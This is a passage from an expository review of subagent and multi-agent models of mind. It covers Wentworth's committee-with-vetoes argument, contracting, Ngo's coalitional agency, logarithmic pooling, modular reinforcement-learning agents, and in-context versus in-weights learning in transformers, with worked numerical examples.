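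The value-free account also gives a different explanation of the rat that presses for food it has come to avoid. A cached value for the pellets would still be high, but a habit built by repetition contains no values, so it fails even the minimal test for an agent. The rat would then be pressing because its goal-directed system failed to stop a habitual response, not because a second system still valued the pellets.

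## Formal models of an agent made of subagents, from 2019

The experiments described so far looked for separate learners inside an animal. From 2019, several writers on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss reasoning and AI, instead started by assuming that a mind has parts with their own preferences, which they call subagents. They asked how these parts could together behave as one agent.

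Kaj Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, begun in 2019, uses little mathematics. It describes the brain as a set of subsystems that communicate partly through a "global neuronal workspace", an idea associated with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In this theory, many processes run unconsciously at the same time, and a person becomes conscious of something when it reaches a brain-wide network that passes it on to the other processes. Sotala connects this with inner conflict in essays on weakness of will, trauma and the merging of conflicting subagents.

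The parts of this picture rest on different kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments support the workspace. For example, a word flashed too briefly for people to see can still speed up their response to a related word, so some processing happens without awareness. Such results don't show that the unconscious processes have goals. The idea that parts of a mind protect one another comes from psychotherapy, especially Internal Family Systems, in which clients talk to their inner "parts" as though they were relatives. A client who finds an anxious part guarding a sad one may have discovered something that was already there, or she may have produced it because the therapist asked about parts. She could feel better in either case, so her improvement doesn't show which happened. The essays on craving and the sense of self draw on meditation, where the main evidence is what meditators notice in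 themselves.

### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues for subagents without relying on introspection. It starts from the familiar result that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. According to theorems of this kind, a system that doesn't waste resources must act as if it assigned each option a numerical utility and always chose the option with the highest. But many of these theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

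Wentworth's counterexample likes pepperoni or mushroom better than plain cheese on a pizza, and likes both toppings together best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent diner would happily swap back and forth for free. The diner's preferences never run in a circle, so nobody can drain its money that way. A committee of two explains the behaviour if each member can veto a trade that makes things worse for that member:

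| Pizza | Member who likes pepperoni | Member who likes mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

No member objects to adding a topping, but swapping one single topping for another lowers one member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes the swap. Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, and here it is two.

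Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different states. No trip leads from one to the other, so the traveller has no preference between them. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Each trader's wealth affects what the market buys next, and no trader will ever agree to give their wealth to another, so the market has no preference between different distributions of wealth.

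Human choices seem to depend on history too, so Wentworth proposes that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers. He would bet that a full scan of a brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single optimiser, though he thinks neither picture is complete.

However, the trades don't determine what each member wants. Two members who each like both toppings could replace the table's columns. One gives cheese 0, mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and the pizza with both toppings 3, and the other swaps the numbers for mushroom and pepperoni. This committee accepts and refuses exactly the same trades, so we can't tell from the trades whether the pepperoni member cares about mushrooms. Statisticians had found a related structure without calling its elements agents. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped completeness from a standard set of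 axioms and obtained preferences represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

The idea that each subagent has a veto also fits some inner conflicts badly. If John Cheever's wish to stay sober had held a veto, he would never have poured the whiskey. One reader of *Why Subagents?* commented that weak-willed people seem to contain tugs-of-war, in which the stronger group of subagents wins. Another replied that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, and that the unanimity rule applies only to those. This keeps the rule, but an observer then has to find out which subagents have a veto on each occasion.

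### Why the members might sign a contract

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong about something more basic. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that a committee with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own members' standards, if the members make a contract in advance. In their example two friends, John and David, must share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about anchovy. The numbers below are invented to fit the rankings:

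| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

If John and David hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. No utility function describes the pair. Because they refuse to trade between mushroom and anchovy, a utility function would have to give those two equal values, and the same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal values too, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

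Now suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they always eat what they started with. If John gives up his veto over anchovy and David gives up his over pepperoni, they eat anchovy on half the evenings and pepperoni on the rest, so overall pepperoni replaces mushroom and the amount of anchovy stays the same. John's average rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

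The bargain fails if one kind of offer is much more common. Suppose that the friends start with mushroom on only 20% of evenings and with anchovy on the other 80%. The two concessions would then cost David more anchovy than they bring him. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the friends sign. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only one in four:

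| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John always, David one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The last arrangement is better than the first for both friends, and it makes them act as one utility maximiser. If we add a third of John's utilities to two-thirds of David's, mushroom is worth 1.33, and anchovy and pepperoni are worth 2.33 each. A single diner with those values would always trade mushroom for anchovy and could let a random draw decide between anchovy and pepperoni, as the contract does. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever preferences have a gap of this kind, some contract offers an improvement, so only a utility maximiser has no reason to change.

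They acknowledge several weaknesses. The friends must agree about which offers to expect, or they may not find terms that both like. The friends also ignore the future while trading but consider it carefully when they sign. This makes sense if a designer or natural selection sets the terms for a short-sighted agent, but less sense if the subagents negotiate for themselves. David must also keep his word when he loses the draw.

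### An agent that looks ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that this argument works only against a short-sighted veto rule. The question mattered to him because he had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it willing to be shut down, and that proposal is unlikely to work if such gaps always close.

Thornley suggested instead that the agent should never follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by every member's utilities and better by at least one member's. It can choose any of the remaining sequences. Suppose the friends hold mushroom and know that someone will offer anchovy and then, if they accept, pepperoni. Under the veto rule they refuse the first offer and stay with mushroom, although they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer. Under Thornley's rule they can't stay with mushroom, so they accept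 the anchovy and may then keep it or take the pepperoni. If mushroom and anchovy were the only options, they would still have no preference between them.

He then poses a dilemma for the contracting argument. An agent that looks ahead already avoids the loss without a contract, while a short-sighted agent doesn't foresee the loss and so has no motive to sign one. A far-sighted designer could still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this is a weaker claim than saying that capable agents will complete their own.

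Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offered theorems to support the claim that incomplete preferences need not make an agent play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that another available one beats. In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that under the proposed rule the agent still comes to behave as though its preferences were complete, only earlier, because it settles on a plan at the start.

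The pizza example suggests that both sides are partly right. When the friends get one offer each evening, no sequence of trades within a single evening is worse for both of them than another, so a rule that looks ahead only within the evening changes nothing. They do better when they compare plans for all the evenings together. They should then avoid any plan that sometimes keeps mushroom and sometimes keeps anchovy, since trading a little more in both cases helps both of them. Each remaining plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some pair of weights, so in this one problem the friends would look like a utility maximiser. But they could use different weights in the next problem, whereas a true utility maximiser would have to keep the same ones.

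An inner committee would thus come to resemble a single agent to the extent that its members can foresee their choices and settle them together. Wentworth and Lorell's contract also needs something to enforce it. Ainslie's bargaining between present and future choices has no outside enforcer either, so his account has to rely on the fear of setting a precedent.

### Coalitions and levels

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, questioned whether a sensible coalition would choose a single utility function. If Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value each cake equally, a merged agent that gives their utilities equal weight scores every division of ten cakes at 5. If Alice's weight rises to 0.51, giving her everything scores 5.1 and giving Bob everything scores 4.9, so Bob gets nothing. No pair of weights makes the agent favour an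 even split. Alice and Bob can get one by having Alice cut and Bob choose. Alice cuts evenly because Bob will take the larger share, and neither has to trust what the other says about their preferences.

The example assumes that each extra cake is worth as much as the last. If n cakes are instead worth √n, then with equal weights of 1, an even split of ten cakes scores 2√5 = 4.47 and giving one person everything scores 3.16, so the merged agent splits evenly. A critic objected more broadly that two merging agents will want an outcome that no alternative improves for both, and that maximising a suitably weighted sum of their utilities produces one. Ngo answered that this holds only for idealised bargaining. Otherwise, each agent gains by lying about its utilities beforehand, and an agent that learns it will get no cake gains by breaking the deal.

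Ngo therefore proposed coalitional agency, in which a coalition should adopt a procedure that each member does best by following honestly. The members may themselves be coalitions. He based the subagents on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain predicts its input and reduces any mismatch by either revising the prediction or acting to make it true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the brain tends to act on rather than revise. Ngo's subagents are clusters of roughly consistent predictions and goals. In his sketch, they forecast events by betting in a market, bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, and vote on what counts as a good result. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 loses by bidding 6, so it gains nothing by exaggerating how well it would do. Ngo called these ideas half-formed, and his hope that utility maximisers would arrive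 at this arrangement by bargaining is a conjecture.

Jan Kulveit wants a theory of this general kind, but it isn't obvious that a market or a vote meets his conditions. According to Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, his group studies the mathematics of complex systems made up of humans and AIs. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a theory in which parts and wholes are the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this condition, because a contract isn't an agent and can't take part in the next vote up. The theory must also be expressive enough to describe real cases, including a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts, and its objects must be able to represent beliefs and goals.

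Kulveit, borrowing from Dennett, counts a group as an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does. Doing so often helps with a corporation and rarely with a crowd in a shopping mall. He compares the subject today to ideas about conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood something that nobody had yet put into common mathematics. He wants a theory that could express even what it means for a person to be kind to her own parts, but none exists yet. He thinks active inference comes close, since it treats everything as roughly a belief.

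A reviewer of the essay added a toy model in which both parts of an agent act intentionally but the whole does not. A choice counts as intentional if it would be the single best choice under some belief and some utility function. Two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both toss. The first might believe that the other will name the opposite side if she names one, but will toss if she tosses. If she gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, naming a side earns 0 and tossing earns an average of 0.5. Her toss can therefore be intentional, and so can the other's. If the pair is treated as one agent, it produces each of the four combinations of heads and tails a quarter of the time. Whatever that agent valued, at least one combination would be worth at least as much as the average of the four, and it could have picked that combination directly. Tossing is therefore never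 its single best choice.

### Are the parts agents at all?

Some critics with a background in neuroscience have denied that a mind is made of agents. One, who had spent a couple of decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, regards Minsky's society of mind as a useful metaphor that is mostly not literally true. On this view a person is one agent who switches between goals, which compete for attention but don't scheme against each other or keep secrets from the person. Another objection is that a system can have many levels of organisation without agency at each of them. A computer is built from transistors, circuits and programs, and agency appears near the top, if anywhere. A person who uses a program to predict the shape of a protein is plausibly one agent with a tool. A mind might likewise have one part that has goals and many that serve it.

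The evidence from rats and people gives these critics some support, since neither a habit built by repetition nor an arbitrator that compares errors is much like a negotiator. Ainslie's interests come closer. Kulveit would reply that an agent at one level can be weak. He gives the example of a university tea appreciation society, which has a little agency of its own although its members have far more. That is reasonable, but the standard is so loose that we learn very little from calling something a subagent until someone specifies what it can do.

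### Multiplying the parts together

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet the demand for a single type by modelling an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it favours. An agent that likes cats gives a high probability to stroking one. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They chose this measure partly because many neural networks are trained to maximise the logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer.

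The simplest way to combine agents is linear pooling, which averages their probabilities. It has the same effect as drawing one agent by lot and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling instead multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its agent's weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z

Here o is an outcome, β₁ and β₂ are weights that add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that thinks an outcome nearly impossible can almost veto it. The combination is also a probability distribution, so it can be a member of a larger combination. Replacing one member with several that combine to give the original leaves the whole unchanged, provided its weight is divided correctly among them.

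An agent gains from joining if outcomes drawn from the pool have a higher average utility for it than outcomes drawn from its own distribution. With two outcomes, this can't happen for every member. If an agent gives probability x₁ to the first outcome and the pool gives it x, the agent's gain is

(x − x₁) × ln(x₁/(1 − x₁))

Suppose the choice is between working and resting, and one part gives working a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled probability of working is 0.786. The second part gains 0.075 because it already favoured working and the pooled probability is higher than its own. The first part also favoured working, but it loses 0.25 because the pooled probability is lower than its own. If the second part had given working a probability of 0.2, the pooled probability would be 0.6, and the first part would lose 0.66 and the second 0.55. When two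 parts differ, the pooled probability always lies between theirs, so pooling can't raise the probability of the favoured option for both.

Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. The more spread out an agent's distribution is, the lower its average utility under that distribution. Averaging different distributions produces a pool that is more spread out than its members are on average, and each member loses further utility to the extent that the pool's probabilities differ from its own. The weighted sum of the members' gains is therefore negative, so at least one member loses.

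A third outcome makes a mutual gain possible under logarithmic pooling. In this case, which follows a construction by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, two parts of a person both strongly favour an evening at home, but one is also drawn to the cinema and the other to the swimming pool:

| Outcome | Part 1 | Part 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
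| Cinema | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
| Swimming | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
| Average utility for each part | −0.333 (own distribution) | −0.333 (own distribution) | −0.561 | −0.204 |

For the cinema, the logarithmic pool multiplies the square roots of 0.1 and 0.001 to get 0.01. Swimming also gets 0.01, and home stays at 0.899. Dividing each value by their total, 0.919, gives the last column. Each part's low probability for the other's outing keeps the pooled probability low, so the person almost always stays at home, which both parts like best. Each part's average utility rises by 0.129. The linear pool gives both outings a higher probability and lowers each part's average utility by 0.228.

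Part 1 does gain by the theory's definition, but the definition is odd. Part 1 gets −0.333 from its own distribution because it sometimes goes out, which it likes less than staying in. If it always stayed at home, it would get −0.106, more than the pool offers, without needing a partner. Much of the benefit therefore comes from becoming less random. Someone who sees the 10% chance of going to the cinema as a taste for occasional variety will not agree that Part 1 has gained by losing it.

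Some sets of agents can't form a pool that benefits all of them, whatever weights they use. A pool that does benefit all its members still does so after any small enough change. Splitting a member into near-copies can't create a mutual gain. A member can gain from joining a group while one of the member's own parts loses, as when a person benefits from a productive team but her wish to sleep does not. This last result fits inner conflict well, since a person can be content when part of her is not. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also apply the theory to rival personas in language models.

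Their framework satisfies Kulveit's first condition better than voting does, but it may not satisfy the others. One distribution has to serve as both belief and goal, and it describes the agent at a single moment, so the framework can't easily represent a part that has mistaken beliefs about the whole or breaks an agreement.

The theorems show how parts could combine into an agent, but not that any brain or network is made this way. One of them makes the parts harder to find, because any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents that pool to it. For example, suppose a person stays at home with probability 0.6 and goes to the cinema or swimming with probability 0.2 each. She could be an equal pool of two parts, one with probabilities of 0.545, 0.364 and 0.091 for these options and the other with the last two swapped. She could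 also be an equal pool of two more extreme parts, one with 0.414, 0.552 and 0.034 and the other with the last two swapped. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases. Lee, Kondor and Ngo accept that the components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could identify inside a trained model.

If a planner and a cache of stored values each chose between boxes with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), logarithmic pooling with weights w and 1 − w would give exactly the weighted mixture that Daw and colleagues fitted to the two-step task. In the worked trial after a rare win, with β = 2.5, the planner would choose box A 27% of the time and the cache would choose it 92% of the time. The pool, with the median weight of 0.39 on planning, chooses it 76% of the time. Since there are only two boxes, the theorem applies, and both learners lose by their own utilities, the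 planner by 0.49 and the cache by 0.42. That doesn't count against the mixture, because a brain need not combine only parts that benefit. The reason to divide the agent into a planner and a cache, rather than in some other way, is that the two should respond differently to a rare transition and may depend on different tissue, neither of which follows from the pooling formula.

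## AI systems that contain several learners, from 2023

The pooling theorems show that behaviour alone can't reveal how many parts an agent has. AI systems should be easier to study than brains, because engineers can read every number a program stores. But people describe three different things as an AI system with several learners. Engineers can build separate learners into one program and add a rule for combining them. A single network can also develop two strategies for the same problem during training, without anyone designing them. And a language model can write out its reasoning as an argument among several voices. The brain's learning systems seem to have separate memories, separate teaching signals and something that sets the balance between them. These AI systems share those features to very different degrees.

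### One learner for each need

An animal needs food, water and warmth at the same time, and looking for one usually means neglecting the others. Engineers usually combine all the needs into one reward and train one learner on it. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of learner with a team of four learners, one for each of four needs.

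The simulated creature lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see the squares around it and its own internal level of each resource, and it moved one square at a time. Every level started at 0.5, and the ideal was 5. A level rose when the creature stepped onto a square with that resource, and all four dropped by 0.004 at every step. The creature had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels fell.

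The reward for a step was the amount by which it reduced the creature's "drive". If d is the distance between a level and its ideal, the single learner's drive is

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Each module in the team uses only its own term, so its drive is d². Suppose the creature is short of food by 3 and of water by 1, and has enough of everything else. The combined drive is √(81 + 1) = 9.06. A drink that ends the thirst lowers the combined drive to 9, so the single learner gets a reward of about 0.06. Without the hunger, the same drink would have given it a reward of 1. The water module gets 1 in both cases, so it has a steadier signal to learn from.

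The creature adds up the four modules' values for each possible move and chooses the one with the highest total. The team and the single learner each had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the team's better performance wasn't due to having more of them.

The team of modules needed much less random exploration than the single learner. A learner that always takes the move it currently values most may never discover a better one, so engineers usually make it act at random for a while. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The team matched or beat the best single learners even when it acted at random only 1% of the time from almost the first step. Dulberg and colleagues think the modules explore for one another. When the food module's values dominate, the creature goes to the food, and the water module learns about places it would not have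 picked.

Halfway through another run, they fixed one internal level at 20, a value the creature had never encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the team kept them steady. The drive formula may explain much of this difference. The stuck level is 15 away from its ideal, so it contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. A food shortage of 1 raises the drive only from 225 to 225.002, so the single learner gets a reward of about 0.002 for ending it, while the food module still gets 1. If the designers had added up the squared distances, the single learner would have got 1 as well. The weakness found in this test is therefore in one way of combining needs, and perhaps not in having a single learner.

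The same group's later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments, including ones that kept changing, and to larger numbers of needs. The modular agents adapted better to the changes and coped better with the added needs, which the group attributes to built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem. They suggest that these advantages may explain why people have so long described themselves as having "multiple selves". The simulations show that a divided agent can do well, which makes such a design plausible for a brain, but they can't show that brains evolved that way.

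The modules resemble Ainslie's interests more than they resemble the rat's two controllers, since they all learn by the same method but pursue different rewards. The group used modules partly because the brain may have no common currency for comparing needs. But adding up the modules' values still requires a common scale at a later stage, as Ainslie's marketplace does. If the food module's values were ten times as large as the others, that module would determine nearly every move.

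Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified another problem with adding values when they analysed this kind of design in 2003. A module that learns by the standard model-free rule values a square as if that module alone would choose every later move. Suppose that from one square the creature could step to food worth 1 or to water worth 1, and either step ends the run. With the discount factor of 0.5 that Dulberg and his co-authors used, the food and water modules each value going to that square at 0.5, for a total of 1. But the creature can take only one of the steps, so going there is worth only 0.5. Another square that leads only to food worth 1.6 gets a total of 0.8, so the creature wrongly chooses the first square. Russell and Zimdars showed that the problem disappears if each module learns from the moves the whole agent actually makes.

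### Weighting learners by their errors

A plain sum gives every learner the same weight, however accurate its predictions have been. In the 2014 theory of arbitration, the human brain gives more control to the system whose recent predictions have been more accurate, and some engineers have borrowed the idea. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, used it to help a program keep learning when the rules of a game change. Neural networks are bad at this because they tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones.

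Their system contains five versions of the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. All five pursue the same score but calculate values differently. One estimates the whole range of scores that might follow an action, and another adds adjustable noise to its parameters to explore. The system gives each network a weight proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the network's squared error and a lower T favours the more accurate networks more strongly. If two networks have errors of 0.2 and 0.4, a T of 0.1 gives them weights of 88% and 12%, and a T of 1 gives them 55% and 45%. The system smooths these weights over time, uses them to average the networks' values, and takes the action with the highest average.

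Jang and Kim tested the system on 26 Atari games, with a million steps in each. Every 200,000 steps they changed either the goal or the chance that the game would replace the chosen action with a random one, or both. In *Frostbite*, for instance, a player normally jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for entering it. Under the altered goal, the igloo no longer mattered and the player only had to survive on the ice.

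The system had a win rate of 50.5% against three rivals: a version made of identical, more sophisticated networks (22.6%), an earlier ensemble called SUNRISE (16.3%), and one of the sophisticated networks on its own (10.6%). But when Jang and Kim replaced their arbitration rule with a random choice among the five networks, the system performed about as well. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training five different networks, although Jang and Kim call arbitration the key to the system's success in their introduction.

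The arbitrator was also not very good at identifying the best network. Jang and Kim trained each network alone to see which did best under each set of rules, then checked whether it was among the two that the system rated most reliable. It was 51% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from picking two of the five at random. A low prediction error is an imperfect sign of skill, since a network that expects no points and earns none makes no errors. Woo and colleagues, studying monkeys, found a related problem with using prediction errors to measure reliability.

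During training, Jang and Kim assign each remembered step of play to one network, usually one that predicted it well, because networks in an ensemble often learn poorly from experience that other members generated. They call this "agency-based sampling", after a person's sense of having caused an action. But each action came from a weighted average of all five networks, so no single network caused it. A network that predicted a step well may not be the one that contributed most to it.

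### Robots with a planner, a habit learner and a sense of danger

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, followed the neuroscience more closely. They simulated four robots that search a walled area of 24 by 36 metres for a hidden radio beacon and succeed when they locate it to within half a metre. Each robot has a model-free learner, a planner and a Pavlovian learner that responds to cues regardless of what the robot's actions achieve.

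An arbitrator sets the balance between the first two. It sorts each learner's prediction errors into near zero, clearly negative and clearly positive, and counts them. If n of a learner's N errors were near zero, its reliability is

n(N + 1)/(N − n)

A learner's reliability is the square of its estimated rate of near-zero errors, divided by the variance of that estimate. It is high if the learner is usually right and has been observed often enough to be sure of that. If 16 of the planner's last 20 errors and 10 of the model-free learner's last 20 were near zero, the planner's reliability is 16 × 21/4 = 84 and the model-free learner's is 10 × 21/10 = 21. The planner's weight is its share of the total, 84/105 = 0.8.

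The model-free learner's record tracks its errors about reward, while the planner's tracks its errors about where a move leads. On a grid with fixed walls, a familiar move nearly always leads where it led last time, so the planner can quickly build a very good record while its estimates of value are still poor. The counting rule also gives old errors as much weight as new ones, so a planner with a long good record would keep much of its influence after the map changed, which is when a robot most needs to detect that the planner is wrong.

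The planner uses the Dyna method, which replays two remembered moves after each real one to update a table of values. The robot consults that table when it chooses a move, so the planner doesn't look ahead at that point. Both learners therefore supply stored values, but they obtain them differently. Gershman and colleagues proposed the same kind of cooperation between planning and stored values in people.

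The Pavlovian learner favours doorways, because a robot that passes through one may get a clear line to the beacon, and discourages moves into areas without satellite positioning. It affects the robot's choice only if it changes the values of some moves relative to others. For example, if two moves are worth 1 and 0 and the robot chooses with probabilities proportional to e^Q, where Q is a move's value, it takes the better one 73% of the time, and adding 5 to both values does not change this. Shan and colleagues therefore add the cue's value only to moves that lead toward a doorway and subtract it from moves into areas without satellite positioning.

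Robots with only the model-free and Pavlovian learners wandered in loops at first, but after 1,200 practice missions they completed the search in 31 steps. Shan and colleagues report that the full system learned faster than standard reinforcement learners and spent less time in the areas without positioning. Some of its caution came from the designers, who set a reward of 8 for reaching a doorway and a penalty of 8 for entering a bad area. They also assumed that the robots had already learned what these cues meant, whereas an animal has to learn that a sound predicts a shock. The robots have searched only a simulated building, for a target that stays still.

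### Two strategies inside one network

A neural network can solve a problem in two ways even if nobody builds separate learners into it. In in-weights learning, the network stores information in its parameters, or weights, during training. In in-context learning, a trained network learns from its current input while its weights stay fixed. A language model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is stored in its weights. If someone tells the model in a message that a "dax" is a kind of spoon, it can use the word correctly in its reply without any change to its weights.

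Developers don't train these abilities separately. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the next item in a text, which strengthens any computation that helps. Remembering facts helps, and so does copying from earlier in the same text, since a name that has appeared once is likely to appear again. But in experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, several groups have found that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade.

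In 2024, Bryan Chan and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between two predictors, one that uses only the weights and one that uses only the context. Suppose, for illustration, that one label in ten in the context is wrong, so that the context predictor makes errors 10% of the time however long training lasts. For an item that has appeared only a few times, the weights predictor might be wrong 40% of the time, so the gate should use the context. After hundreds of examples, the weights predictor might be wrong only 2% of the time, so the gate should switch to the weights. This is much like the 2005 theory of habits, in which the tree search is more accurate when data are scarce and the cache takes over with practice.

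Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the inside of a trained transformer and found a less tidy arrangement than two predictors and a gate. The transformer had only two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that pick out relevant earlier items in the input and copy information from them.

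The network had to label 12,800 handwritten characters, each drawn in 20 ways and each with a fixed label. A training example showed two characters with their labels, then a third for the network to label. The third was always the same character as one of the first two, so the network could either copy the label from the matching character or recall it from earlier training.

Singh and his colleagues swapped the labels to find out which strategy the network was using. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25. In the test, the researchers show the network X with 25 and Y with 24, then ask it for X's label. The network answers 25 if it relies on the context and 24 if it relies on its weights.

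Early in training, the network followed the context. From about 3 million to 20 million training examples, it used both the context and what it had stored in its weights, and relied increasingly on the weights. By the end, if the context contained the label it had learned in training, even next to the wrong character, the network chose that label over the other one 98.7% of the time. It did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing. The network used its memory only to choose between labels it could see, which Singh and his colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning.

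Both strategies use the same mechanism in the second layer, where heads look for the label whose attached information matches the character to be labelled, then copy that label to the output. In the early strategy, heads in the first layer attach to each label some information about the character just before it. In the late strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, and Singh and his colleagues think that they then turn it into something like a typical picture of its character.

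They tested this by mixing parts from different stages of training. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, all but the very earliest behaved almost as they had before. When they froze the first layer at some stage, the network kept behaving as it did at that stage, even though its other parts went on changing. So the first layer determined which strategy the network followed.

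### Competing and cooperating

The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all, although training eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on examples with randomly reassigned labels, so that only the context could help. The new network struggled to learn the in-context strategy, which the first network had picked up quickly. It learned fast when they gave it the first network's fully trained second layer, so the rival strategy had made the in-context strategy easier to learn.

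That second layer came from a network that had once used the context, so it might have kept some trace of this. For a stricter test, they took second layers from a network that had seen only examples it could solve with information stored in its weights, not from context. The layers helped a new network learn from context only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training. Layers taken earlier were presumably too unformed, and those taken later too specialised. Once the weights-based strategy had fully formed, the in-context strategy didn't appear even when they switched to the ordinary examples.

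Singh and his colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition", and they reduce it to a small mathematical model. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

Loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + competition

E₁ is the in-context strategy's error, and E₂ is the weights-based strategy's error. The strategies share some components, so progress on one helps the other. The number μ (mu) makes the in-context strategy slightly worse in the long run. The competition term is above zero whenever both strategies have their own first-layer parts in place.

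If both errors start at 1 and μ is 0.1, the loss without the competition term begins at (1 + 0.1) × 1 = 1.1. The in-context strategy has fewer numbers to learn (20 against 160 in the simulation), so it forms first, and the loss drops to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. When the slower strategy brings E₂ to 0, the first term is 0 whatever E₁ is. Only the competition term remains, and training removes it by dismantling the in-context strategy. In the simulation, the slower strategy also got briefly worse while the in-context strategy was forming. Singh and his colleagues then found the same dip in the record of their real transformer.

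If μ were 0, the in-context strategy could bring the loss to 0 by itself and would persist. Singh and his colleagues reasoned that this strategy was at a disadvantage in their task because the matching character in the context was usually a different drawing. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted to the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer that learned from longer examples. This is good evidence for the model, since the prediction could easily have failed.

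The detailed evidence about circuits comes only from the two-layer network, which had no other processing between its attention layers and learned from character images. In the 12-layer network, in-context learning declined so slowly on the ordinary examples that it had not fully disappeared when training stopped. Large language models learn from far more varied data and retain in-context learning. The experiments show how one strategy can help build another and then displace it, but they do not show that this happens in commercial models.

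Chan's gated model has a gate that compares two complete predictors, but Singh's network has no such component. Its training strengthens whatever reduces the loss, and after training the balance between the strategies is fixed in the weights. Damage to the shared second layer would remove both strategies, whereas a rat can lose its habits and still plan.

### Several voices in one text

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct answers. The written reasoning often contains questions, objections and changes of mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that this reasoning resembles a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise, and that this partly explains why the models do well. They cite Minsky's *The Society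 of Mind* as a forerunner.

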